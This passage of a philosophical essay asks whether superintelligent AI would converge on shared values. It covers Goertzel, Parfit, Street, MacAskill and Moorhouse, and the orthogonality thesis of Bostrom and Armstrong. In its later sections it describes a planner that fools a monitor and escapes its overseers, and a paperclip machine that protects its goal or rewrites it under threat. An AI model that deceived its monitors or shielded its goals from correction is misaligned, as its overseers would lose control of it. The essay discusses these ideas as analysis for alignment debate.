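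Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure open-ended intelligence. They define a system's integration as the sum of the uncertainties of its parts minus the uncertainty of the whole. If two switches are each on half the time, their integration is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits when they are independent and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit when they always match. A set of perfect copies does nothing interesting, so Weinbaum and Veitas want to balance integration against "operational complexity", the variety of states the whole can take, which they say is highest when the parts are independent. But their formula for operational complexity adds up the information that groups of parts carry about each other, which is zero when the parts are independent. For two switches, it always gives the same number as integration, so the two measures can't be balanced against each other. They describe the formulas as simplified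 and list measurement as an open problem. Until someone solves it, nobody can check whether systems that are more intelligent in their sense have more values in common.

On this theory, values come out of individuation and don't have to exist beforehand to guide it. A toddler may want her friend's toy and also want her friend to keep playing with her, and after many quarrels they may settle on taking turns. Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a market where sellers of the same good start with different prices, which move closer together as buyers and sellers exchange information. This is a kind of convergence, but only among people in contact. Two islands that never trade can settle on different prices, and by the same reasoning two groups of minds that develop apart could settle on different values.

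Weinbaum and Veitas don't say which values will emerge, and they write that open-ended intelligence seems "inherently unpredictable as to its final products". A new individual also need not benefit anything around it. In one of their examples, social pressures stress a person, and one of her cells mutates and becomes cancerous. The cancerous cell is as stable as a healthy one, but the person is ill. Their theory describes how a machine might come to care about something other than paperclips, but gives no reason to think that different machines would care about the same thing.

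### Staying the same and changing

Goertzel added shared aims to the theory in *Open-Ended Motivations*, an undated blog post that he probably wrote in 2021 or soon afterwards, since he calls a 2021 paper of his recent. He defines open-ended intelligence as the ability to keep a system going as an individual, and to transform it into something beyond its current reality, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. He turns both parts of this definition into a goal, G0, which is to maintain individuation and to self-transcend by growing into something broader that one's present self could not understand. A further goal, G1, is to enable G0 for all systems. The emphasis on maintaining oneself is his own, since Weinbaum and Veitas denied that sense-making is biased toward preserving any identity.

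The two parts of G0 conflict. To become an adult, a child has to lose much of what makes her the child she is, but something of her has to last for her to have grown up. Goertzel connects this with Hegel's opposition between Being and Becoming and accepts it as a genuine contradiction. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Paraconsistent logic blocks this inference, so people can reason about a contradiction without having to accept every other statement. Goertzel uses a version in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. He says that for anyone who is really growing, "Future me is the same as past me" is generally both true and false.

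Goertzel expresses the paradox as two implications. The first is that a strong individual can transform itself radically. The second, to which he gives a truth value of only about 0.5, is that a radical transformation leaves it no longer a strong individual. Applying them in turn gives a mind that alternates between consolidating and transforming itself. According to Goertzel, a mind that thinks quickly but remembers little will experience sudden breaks, because it forgets the steps that led from one stage to the next, much as adults forget how they learned to talk. He also says a mind can fail by becoming so attached to small habits that it stops developing, or by putting everything into change and dissolving.

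The contradiction may be less deep than he thinks. An adult is the same as the child she was in some respects, such as her bodily history, and different in others, such as her beliefs. Once we specify the respects, we no longer need an unusual logic. But we still have to trade stability against change, and G0 doesn't specify how to weigh them. A mind that altered one habit every million years and a mind that rebuilt itself every hour could both count as following it. Behaviour that would count against G0 is also hard to find, because a mind that stays the same maintains its individuation and one that changes may be transcending itself.

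Goertzel maps G0 onto his older values of joy, growth and choice. Self-transcendence implies growth. Individuation generally brings choice, because an individual is a source of its own actions, and joy, because joy is increasing unity. The link with joy is the weakest. In *Joy, Growth and Choice* he had said that joy could exist in a cosmos without individuals, and that it includes minds coming together. If ten people merged into one mind, unity would increase, but ten individuals would disappear along with their separate choices. Goertzel can reply that the merged mind is an individual at a higher level, and he does say that a society could fuse into one mind in an open-endedly intelligent way. The merger would still increase joy while overriding the choice of anyone who hadn't wanted to merge.

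G0 concerns only the mind that holds it, and a mind could pursue it by absorbing its neighbours. G1 would prevent this, but Goertzel doesn't derive G1 from G0. He came closest to arguing for G1 in 2004, when he wrote that being good to others is usually an effective way to get them to contribute to the joy and growth of the universe. This makes kindness an instrumental goal. A superintelligence that was kind only for this reason would stop being kind once people had nothing left to contribute, which might happen quickly.

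Goertzel also suggests that the universe may favour G1. He writes that such a tendency would act as an immune system against paperclip maximisers, but he introduces the whole idea with "if". In the same passage he cites the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that the universe tends to form habits and also endlessly produces novelty. Habits might help things persist and novelty might help them change, so Peirce's ideas give some support to G0, but they give no reason to expect that things will help one another.

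### Whether the claim is true by definition

According to Goertzel, no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy its own individuality. He would class a machine that did it as a "rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" instead of a general intelligence. If a machine devoted to paperclips doesn't count as intelligent, then every intelligent mind shares G0 by definition, whatever anyone builds. Classifying the paperclip machine differently wouldn't make it less dangerous.

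Goertzel grants that such a machine may be possible. He also says that someone could build AIXItl, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, so that it was poor at both individuation and self-transcendence. Hutter designed AIXItl to collect as much reward as possible in any environment a computer can simulate, so it would do extremely well by the definition of intelligence that he and Legg proposed. Goertzel therefore seems to accept that a system can be extremely good at achieving goals without having open-ended aims. Bostrom needs little more than that for the orthogonality thesis, since by intelligence he means something close to skill at achieving goals.

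The argument about self-destruction doesn't depend on the definition, but it covers few cases. A paperclip machine would have to turn itself into paperclips only after it had used up everything else. Until then it would have good reason to protect and improve itself, and for millions of years an observer might mistake it for a mind that valued its own growth. Other fixed goals never require self-destruction. A machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi forever could remain an individual and keep redesigning itself to calculate faster.

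Goertzel could make the claim testable by choosing a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to goals, such as skill across a wide range of tasks. Researchers could then check whether more skilful systems are more likely to abandon narrow goals.

### Predicting goals that nobody can foresee

Goertzel says that we can often identify an open-ended mind's goals in hindsight, but that it is generally impossible or infeasible to foresee them once the mind has transcended itself. This is hard to reconcile with a forecast that such minds will value joy, growth and choice. He could reply that he predicts only the general direction, just as the parents of a two-year-old can be fairly sure that she will want friends, even though they can't tell what job she will have. But they know this because billions of children with the same biology have grown up before her, whereas nobody has ever watched a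 superintelligence develop. And if self-transcendence produces a mind that its earlier self could not have understood, the new mind might have no interest in G0.

Following Hegel, he conjectures that change comes from opposed elements in a system, so features that already combine opposites may last longer. For example, a group whose members support both each other's individuality and each other's growth might hold together longer than one whose members don't. This may be true of some groups, but it doesn't imply that minds outside such a group would want to join one.

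In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) is even more doubtful that machines will keep the goals we give them. He agrees with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones. He partly agrees that its new goals will have little in common with human values. He disagrees that this would probably mean human extinction, since very advanced machines might go somewhere we can't detect and leave us alone. In that case, we might survive even though the machines didn't share our values.

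He also argues that competition would favour AIs that don't try to preserve their identity. An AI willing to build any kind of successor has more designs to choose from than one that builds only successors that continue its own identity, so Goertzel expects the first AI's descendants to win. If he is right, selection would favour self-transcendence but eliminate concern for individuation, the other half of G0. The winners would aim to make the most powerful successors they could. That goal is closer to the rival attractor proposed by the philosopher Nick Land, intelligence that seeks its own increase, than to joy or choice. Goertzel doubts that such a simple contest is likely.

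### Minds that people raise

A better argument against Bostrom does not depend on a new definition of intelligence. Goertzel thinks superintelligences with arbitrary goals are possible but not worth worrying about, as he had told Muehlhauser in 2012. He compares them to your head spontaneously turning into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, which the laws of thermodynamics allow but nobody worries about. People at the Singularity Institute liked to say that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel thinks they may well be right, but that nobody is going to pick one at random. People will design the first such machines, teach them and work with them, and later machines will develop from those.

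He compares this to a child's development. As she grows, she becomes interested in different things, rather than just getting better at pursuing what she wanted when she was two, as some of her genes become active at certain stages and the people around her teach her more. Goertzel thinks that an AI built to maximise its original goal forever could not develop like this, and that Bostrom's examples of goals going wrong apply mainly to such machines. In one, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thinks an AI that absorbed human values by living among people would be less prone to such failures, though he admits that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

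Weinbaum made a similar point in 2015, saying that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". But he also accepted that engineers could force rigid goals on intelligent machines, and he called this a very dangerous path. Bostrom would agree that it is possible and dangerous.

Ten years later, Goertzel used the same argument in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* against a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He concedes that in theory an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. His evidence is that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate, and that training can influence how language models behave. The evidence from training supports his opponents at least as well as it supports him. If developers can train a system to be kind, its values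 depend on its training, and someone else could train a similar system to be cruel.

The comparison with the chicken also makes Goertzel's case look stronger than it is. Physicists can estimate how improbable the chicken is, but nobody can do that for a single-minded superintelligence. Goertzel complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky present intuitions as near-certainties, yet his own view that such a machine is "very unlikely" is also an intuition. Besides, nobody is trying to make the chicken, whereas, as he points out in *Open-Ended Motivations*, most researchers who build agents that learn from experience train them to maximise a reward. He expects companies and governments to produce more closed-ended systems than open networks such as SingularityNET, the decentralised AI project he leads. If so, the minds that people build may be less open-ended than he would like.

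Goertzel's point about upbringing answers the argument from random minds. But if machines end up with values like ours because we raised them, the similarity comes from a common origin, and a civilisation that raised its machines differently could get different values. In 2004, he noted that if mind will settle into the same state whatever we do, the only ethical question left is whether that state is better than staying as we are. In 2025, he wrote that AI's effects will depend on its design, its owners and its early uses, and that the most important work is to raise our "mind children" well. If there were a universal attractor, a good upbringing could reduce the harm a young AI did along the way, but it would not change the AI's final values.

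## Whether reason leads every mind to the same values

Machines that people raised to be kind would owe their kindness to their upbringing. Some philosophers hope that minds can come to share values whatever their upbringing. Two civilisations that never met would both discover that there is no largest prime if they studied numbers long enough. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths too, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If so, perhaps any mind that thinks well enough will find these truths and live by them.

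The argument from moral truth to convergence has three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move that mind to act on them.

The argument that reason leads every mind to the same values has three premises: moral truths exist, intelligence discovers them, and discovering them changes what a mind pursues. If all three are true, minds that start with different final goals will come to share some final goals by reasoning. If any one is false, the argument gives no reason to expect a machine built to make paperclips to change its goal. There might be no moral truths for it to discover, it might not discover them, or it might learn that paperclips are worthless and still be motivated to make them. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together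 only about a 34 percent chance.

*Against Coercion* (2026), a paper that treats AI alignment as a social contract, argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them, and an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow them whatever its designers want. But the paper also holds that a free agent can do wrong, which casts doubt on the claim that such an AI will follow moral truths. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it would be folly to bet humanity's future on this kind of argument. He adds that, for humans to be safe, the true moral claims must also be good for them when AIs apply those claims.

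### Disagreement among careful people

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave one of the best arguments that some things are worth caring about whatever we want. Objectivity in ethics and practical reasoning was his central concern, according to Richard Yetter Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics*. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes, and that the days of the week are only a convention. Most people think he has a reason to avoid the agony even though he doesn't want to. If they are right, at least one truth about what is worth doing doesn't depend on anyone's desires.

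The example supports the first premise but somewhat weakens the others. The man has made no factual mistake and his preferences are consistent, so it's hard to see what extra intelligence would correct. Even if he became a brilliant mathematician, he might still prefer to have all his operations on Tuesdays.

Disagreement among philosophers is a further difficulty. Mathematicians usually agree once they have checked a proof. But utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, and Kantians, who think some acts are wrong even when they produce more of it, have read each other's arguments for two centuries and still disagree. Parfit's early answer was that ethics without religion is a young subject. He wrote at the end of his first book that "it is not irrational to have high hopes" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*).

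In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit tried to show that the main moral traditions disagree less than people think. Allan Gibbard's review in the London Review of Books quotes his image of Immanuel Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. Kant asked which principles a person could will everyone to follow. Parfit asked instead which principles everyone could rationally will that everyone accept. He argued that each of us has strong reasons to want things to go as well as possible, and that everyone could rationally agree only to the principles that make things go best. The revised Kantian formula therefore leads to rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Parfit made a similar argument about the theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an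 act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He called the combination of these three views the Triple Theory.

Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, says that Kant's and Scanlon's formulas both need revising before they support rule consequentialism, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that reason leads minds to the same values. Kitcher (2017), in *The Lure of the Peak*, largely agrees with critics that Parfit selected the parts of each tradition that already resembled one another. The traditions also developed in the same European debate, so some of the likeness comes from a common origin. Even people who agree to follow the best rules can disagree about what counts as best. One rule consequentialist might want a universe full of pleasure, another one where everyone fares equally well, and another an endlessly complex one.

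Parfit also predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and was free from distorting influences. Nobody can test this, because these conditions have never held. Defenders of the prediction would also need to define a distorting influence before looking at anyone's conclusions. Otherwise they could explain away every disagreement as the result of one.

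There can be a moral truth even if people persistently disagree about it. People argued for more than two thousand years about whether matter is made of atoms before evidence settled the question. Moral disagreement does suggest that human intelligence hasn't been enough to find the moral truth so far, but a believer in convergence can reply that a much greater intelligence would find it.

### What evolution did to our moral judgement

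Cleverer people tend to reason better about most subjects, perhaps including ethics. In a 2024 blog post, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is fairly weak evidence. Many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish friends and colleagues whom the Nazis drove out, and two German physicists with Nobel Prizes, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, backed Hitler in the 1920s. The scientists were also all human, so they had much in common besides intelligence.

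The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that humans have been approaching moral truth. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from judgements that people make almost everywhere: that their own survival and their family's matter, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help with help. People could have believed the opposite, but those who thought that kinship was a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to feel some of the same urges, such as the urge to help a chimpanzee that has groomed them. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that they should kill another male's offspring, and females might not have held it against them.

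A moral realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, then letting them shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could land there by luck, but we would more probably end up somewhere else. A realist could reply that reflection corrects our course. Street answers that when we reflect on our values, we test some of them against others. If evolution pushed all of them off course, the values we use for the test are as unreliable as the ones we are testing.

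The realist could say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could see moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Our ancestors were more likely to survive and reproduce if they helped those who helped them, whether or not this was right, just as a Venus flytrap is if it snaps shut on an insect. Her explanation doesn't require moral truths, and it shows why we make these particular judgements. She concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. If she is right, intelligent lions could reflect as carefully as we do and reach different values without making a mistake.

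Defenders of moral truth have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the usual objections to the cheetah explanation fail. David Enoch suggests a less direct link between our values and moral truth. If survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution made us value what helps us survive, then our values will partly match the truth even though nobody ever perceived that truth. This argument works only if we may assume from the start that survival is good, and an intelligent lion or a paperclip machine might not accept that assumption.

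The reply most relevant to machines compares ethics with astrophysics. Our ancestors gained nothing from understanding stars, but we can understand them because we have a general ability to reason. Perhaps moral insight is another by-product of that ability, and a superintelligence would have much more of it. Street answers that grasping moral truths would take a highly specialised capacity, which is no more likely to arise by accident than the human eye. Her answer seems too quick, because people have discovered a great deal of abstract mathematics without a specialised capacity for it. But mathematicians can find their mistakes by looking for contradictions, and astronomers can check their predictions against observations. A mind that ranks paperclips above everything else may contradict neither itself nor any observation, so it's unclear how reasoning would expose the error.

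In its abstract, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* also questions whether natural selection produced morality in the way Street supposes. Even if it didn't, her problem would remain. Chappell points out in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that moral facts don't cause anything on Parfit's view, so the same worry arises whatever caused our moral beliefs. A machine didn't evolve, but we would still need to explain why its training would lead it toward moral truth.

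Chappell, himself a realist, argues in *Knowing What Matters* that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge wherever that psychology came from, without having to prove that it is more reliable than the alternatives. This may be a good defence of what humans know. But accepting it means abandoning the second premise, because a superintelligence with the wrong kind of psychology could miss the truth forever.

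### Whether feeling pleasure is enough

Anyone who has burned her hand seems to know that pain is bad without needing a theory of ethics. Some philosophers argue that any mind capable of pleasure would similarly see that pleasure is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a view of this kind, in which goodness is a property of certain experiences and having one of them makes you more likely to believe that it is good. The view would support all three premises, since pleasure would be good, we would learn this by feeling it, and the feeling would attract us. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it.

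Street denies that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. She defines pain as a sensation that the creature having it takes as a reason to make it stop. After surgery or certain drugs, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. By her definition, they are no longer in pain. If taking a sensation as a reason to make it stop is part of what makes it painful, then the badness of pain depends on an attitude. If it isn't, a species could have our pain sensations and enjoy them. The realist would then have to explain why evolution happened to make us dislike exactly the sensations that really are bad.

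Street may be right about this without ruling out convergence. If disliking pain is part of being in pain, then every creature that can suffer shares at least one attitude with every other. But that attitude is only a wish to avoid one's own pain, and a torturer who knows what pain is like may still enjoy causing it. Parfit would say that ignoring pain because it is someone else's is as arbitrary as ignoring it because it falls on a Tuesday, but many people think that whose pain it is matters much more than which day it falls on. A machine that felt nothing would never have the evidence that comes from being in pain, however intelligent it was.

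### Knowing the good without caring about it

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Learning that a shop closes at five makes you hurry only if you want something from it, and Hume thought learning a moral fact would be no different. He wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger isn't contrary to reason. On this view, a machine that wants only to make paperclips could know every moral truth and use that knowledge only when it helped to make paperclips.

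Philosophers call someone an amoralist if he understands morality well but doesn't care about it. He might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples of amoralists.

Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. In his 2024 article, also titled *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines Olle Häggström's argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral if internalism is true and there are knowable moral truths. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than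 others to reject internalism.

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it doesn't help. An internalist would agree that the unmoved professor exists, but would say that he uses moral words without making real moral judgements. Likewise, a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then turns us all into paperclips hasn't sincerely judged that killing is wrong. Internalism therefore supports the third premise by making the second harder to defend, since discovering a moral truth now includes caring about it, and intelligence may not be enough for that. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither.

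Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect knowledge and motivation to develop together. According to Dung, Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits. This could make most intelligent systems moral, though Railton doesn't claim it would make all of them moral. Dung replies that a machine could be the best in the world at moral reasoning and still have no motive to apply it to its own goals.

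Kant thought that reason alone can motivate us. His test for a principle was whether we could will that everyone act on it. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it can't will this, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his plan would fail. But a machine whose principle was to turn everything into paperclips could will that everyone else do so too. Kant would answer that the machine must also treat other rational beings as ends in themselves, and his followers have tried to show why any agent has to accept that.

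Alan Gewirth made the most ambitious attempt to derive shared values from reason in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that every agent has purposes and needs freedom and some basic well-being to achieve them, so it must hold that others ought not to take away its freedom or well-being. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Other agents have the same ground, so it would contradict itself if it denied them the same right. If the argument works, it applies even to the paperclip machine.

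The weak point is the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and will defend it, but she doesn't think her opponent does wrong by taking it. A paperclip machine could likewise resist being switched off without believing that others ought to leave it on. Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian, argued in 1996 that we can't treat our goals as worth pursuing unless we value our own capacity to choose them, and that consistency then requires us to value the same capacity in others. A critic can reply that he values his capacity because it is his. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count only for himself. But I can understand why you want to win a chess game without acquiring any reason to let you win.

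Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), claims that fully rational creatures would come to have the same desires about what to do. Sobel, in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith gives no adequate reason to expect this. The answer depends largely on what "fully rational" means. The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays might be fully rational if that only requires accurate beliefs and consistent desires. If it also requires caring about the right things, then fully rational minds agree by definition, and a machine that cares only about making paperclips counts as irrational however intelligent it is.

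### What the moral truth would favour

Even if all three premises were true, minds would converge on the moral truth, which might have nothing to do with growth. According to The New York Review of Books, the moral truths Parfit believed in included that happiness is good, that suffering is bad and that nobody could ever deserve to suffer. If pleasure is what matters, the best universe might be very simple. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a life designed only for pleasure could resemble an undifferentiated state of bliss. If duty is what matters, villagers who kept their promises and lived the same way for a million years would have done nothing wrong. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people better off can be bad because it increases inequality. Perfectionism, a tradition going back to Aristotle, supports growth the most because it holds that developing one's abilities is good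 in itself, but even a perfectionist needn't want the universe to become more complex.

We can test whether growth is good in itself by imagining a civilisation that doubles its population, its knowledge and the intricacy of its machines every century. Everyone in it is in constant pain, nobody gets anything they want, and nobody elsewhere benefits. Anyone who believes growth is good in itself has to say that each doubling adds something good, even if the extra suffering outweighs it. Most people would probably see nothing good in the doublings. Goertzel would also reject this civilisation, but he would do so because his principle includes joy and choice as well as growth.

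Freedom has a stronger claim to being valued for its own sake. John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with a friend he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes up, is delighted, and never tries the door. Unlocking it would change nothing that he does or feels. If you still think his evening would be better with the door unlocked, you probably value freedom at least a little for its own sake. The feeling may come partly from worrying that he will want to leave later, and to that extent freedom matters only as a means. Even if some of the feeling remains without that worry, it is a reason to leave people's doors unlocked, and gives little support to filling the universe with as many options as possible.

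If growth turned out to be good in itself, minds might produce some of it without caring about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list knowledge, life and complex systems among the things that could be good in themselves and that people will probably create anyway as means to other goals. They expect people to create less of these things than they would if they wanted them for their own sake. Similarly, someone who reads to be well informed will usually own fewer books than someone who wants as many books as possible.

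### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They ask whether there will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to bring it about. These people must be motivated by the good as such, so someone who helps the poor would not count if she would continue even after learning that something else was better. If such convergence were likely, even a global dictatorship might turn out well, because the dictator would discover what matters and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

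They think it is unlikely that reason leads every mind to the same values. People widely value health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may be only about means. Outside pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot may be close together after ten metres but very far apart after a hundred miles.

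More reflection might not lead people to the same values, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to strike most people as strange or even alien, so people might learn it without being moved by it, or avoid learning it. In their example, enough years of ethical reflection might convince you that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, but you probably wouldn't want to act on that conclusion when buying them a birthday present today. If realism is false, there is no correct view for people to converge on. Even two utilitarians who want to fill the universe with pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

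The essay's standard for convergence is stricter than the one most believers in convergence have in mind. Two civilisations that both came to value growth would not meet it if they disagreed about which kind was best. Someone who expects only a shared general direction could therefore accept much of the essay.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also find it less plausible that humans will converge on values that aliens and AIs don't share. They think human nature is too vague to lead everyone to such specific values, so it is more likely either that almost nobody converges or that something about the world leads very different minds to the same values. They recommend acting as if this broader convergence is possible, mainly because our actions would achieve more if it is. That may be a sensible policy, but it isn't evidence that such convergence will happen.

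They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, and a small minority wants as much well-being as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise. None of this requires anyone to change their final goals, so cooperation between very different minds wouldn't show that their values had converged.

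Trade is less useful when groups want to use the same things in incompatible ways. Two religions that care about nothing except worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Trade also helps only if some people hold the correct moral view and have something to trade with, which is less likely if a few people hold all the power. A majority could ban what a minority values most. Threats could be even worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

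## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

If reasoning doesn't lead every mind to the same values, a very intelligent machine might want almost anything. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gets its name from treating intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. According to the thesis, agents could exist at nearly every point on the graph, so knowing that an agent is very intelligent rules out few, if any, final goals.

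One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is much simpler.

### Building a clever agent around any goal

The purest example is AIXI, the ideal agent behind Hutter's more limited AIXItl. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward across all these programs. The reward is a number supplied from outside. If it rises with each paperclip, AIXI pursues paperclips. Making it rise with each poem instead would make AIXI pursue poems, without changing the rest of the calculation.

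No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a second step. He imagines asking an AIXI that wants paperclips to design the best paperclip-making mind that could run on real hardware. If it succeeds, such a mind can exist even though AIXI can't. Someone who thinks no intelligent agent could have this goal must expect AIXI to fail. They must also expect a human society to fail, even if it worked on the problem for a million years with huge resources and under threat of destruction.

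This step has a gap, because the best possible design for some goal might still be poor, as the best possible raft made of sugar is still a bad raft. Armstrong's argument about Oracles helps to fill it. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. An ordinary AI with the goal of making paperclips could ask an Oracle what each of its plans would lead to, then carry out the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who calls that impossible has to say that Oracles are impossible, or that their forecasts become useless to anyone with the wrong goal. The second claim is hard to believe, since the same knowledge of drug doses helps both a nurse and a poisoner.

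Armstrong also argues that a person with a gun to her head will put all her ingenuity into whatever the gunman wants, without becoming any less clever. Engineers could combine both roles in one machine, with a clever planner and a simple monitor that counts paperclips and erases the planner if it makes too few. The monitor becomes less reliable as the planner grows more intelligent, because the planner may learn to fool it, and Armstrong accepts that a vastly superhuman planner could trick a whole committee of overseers. But a planner that escaped would go back to pursuing its original goal, which in this example is only to survive.

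### What the thesis does not claim

Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and it's hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. The same goes for an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less intelligent. Other goals are too complicated for an agent to act on intelligently, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time.

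He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal doesn't have to be achievable. An agent could devote itself to disproving a basic rule of logic, much as mathematicians have occasionally tried to show that classical logic contradicts itself.

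The claim is only about what is possible, so even if Armstrong is right, most of the minds that people build could still converge on common goals. He doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary independently as a mind develops, and he says that his arguments about the machines humans could build make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. He thinks its main use for AI designers is as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

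### Why an agent protects its goals

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could exist and later change its goal. The usual reason to doubt that it would is that it has to use its present goal to decide whether to change it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines such a machine considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

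Sometimes the same standard favours a change of goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine calculates that obeying will produce more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Threats and bargains could make many machines change their goals in this way, but the new goals would be whatever the stronger party wanted.

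The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than maximising paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

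An agent may also have a reason to protect its goals but be unable to do so. A young idealist may intend never to care about money and still care about it at fifty. A machine that redesigns itself thousands of times could make mistakes that gradually change its goals. But Armstrong asks why such mistakes would make the goals of different machines converge. If a thousand machines each lost their original goals by accident, we would expect a wider variety of goals afterwards.

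### Whether the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence"

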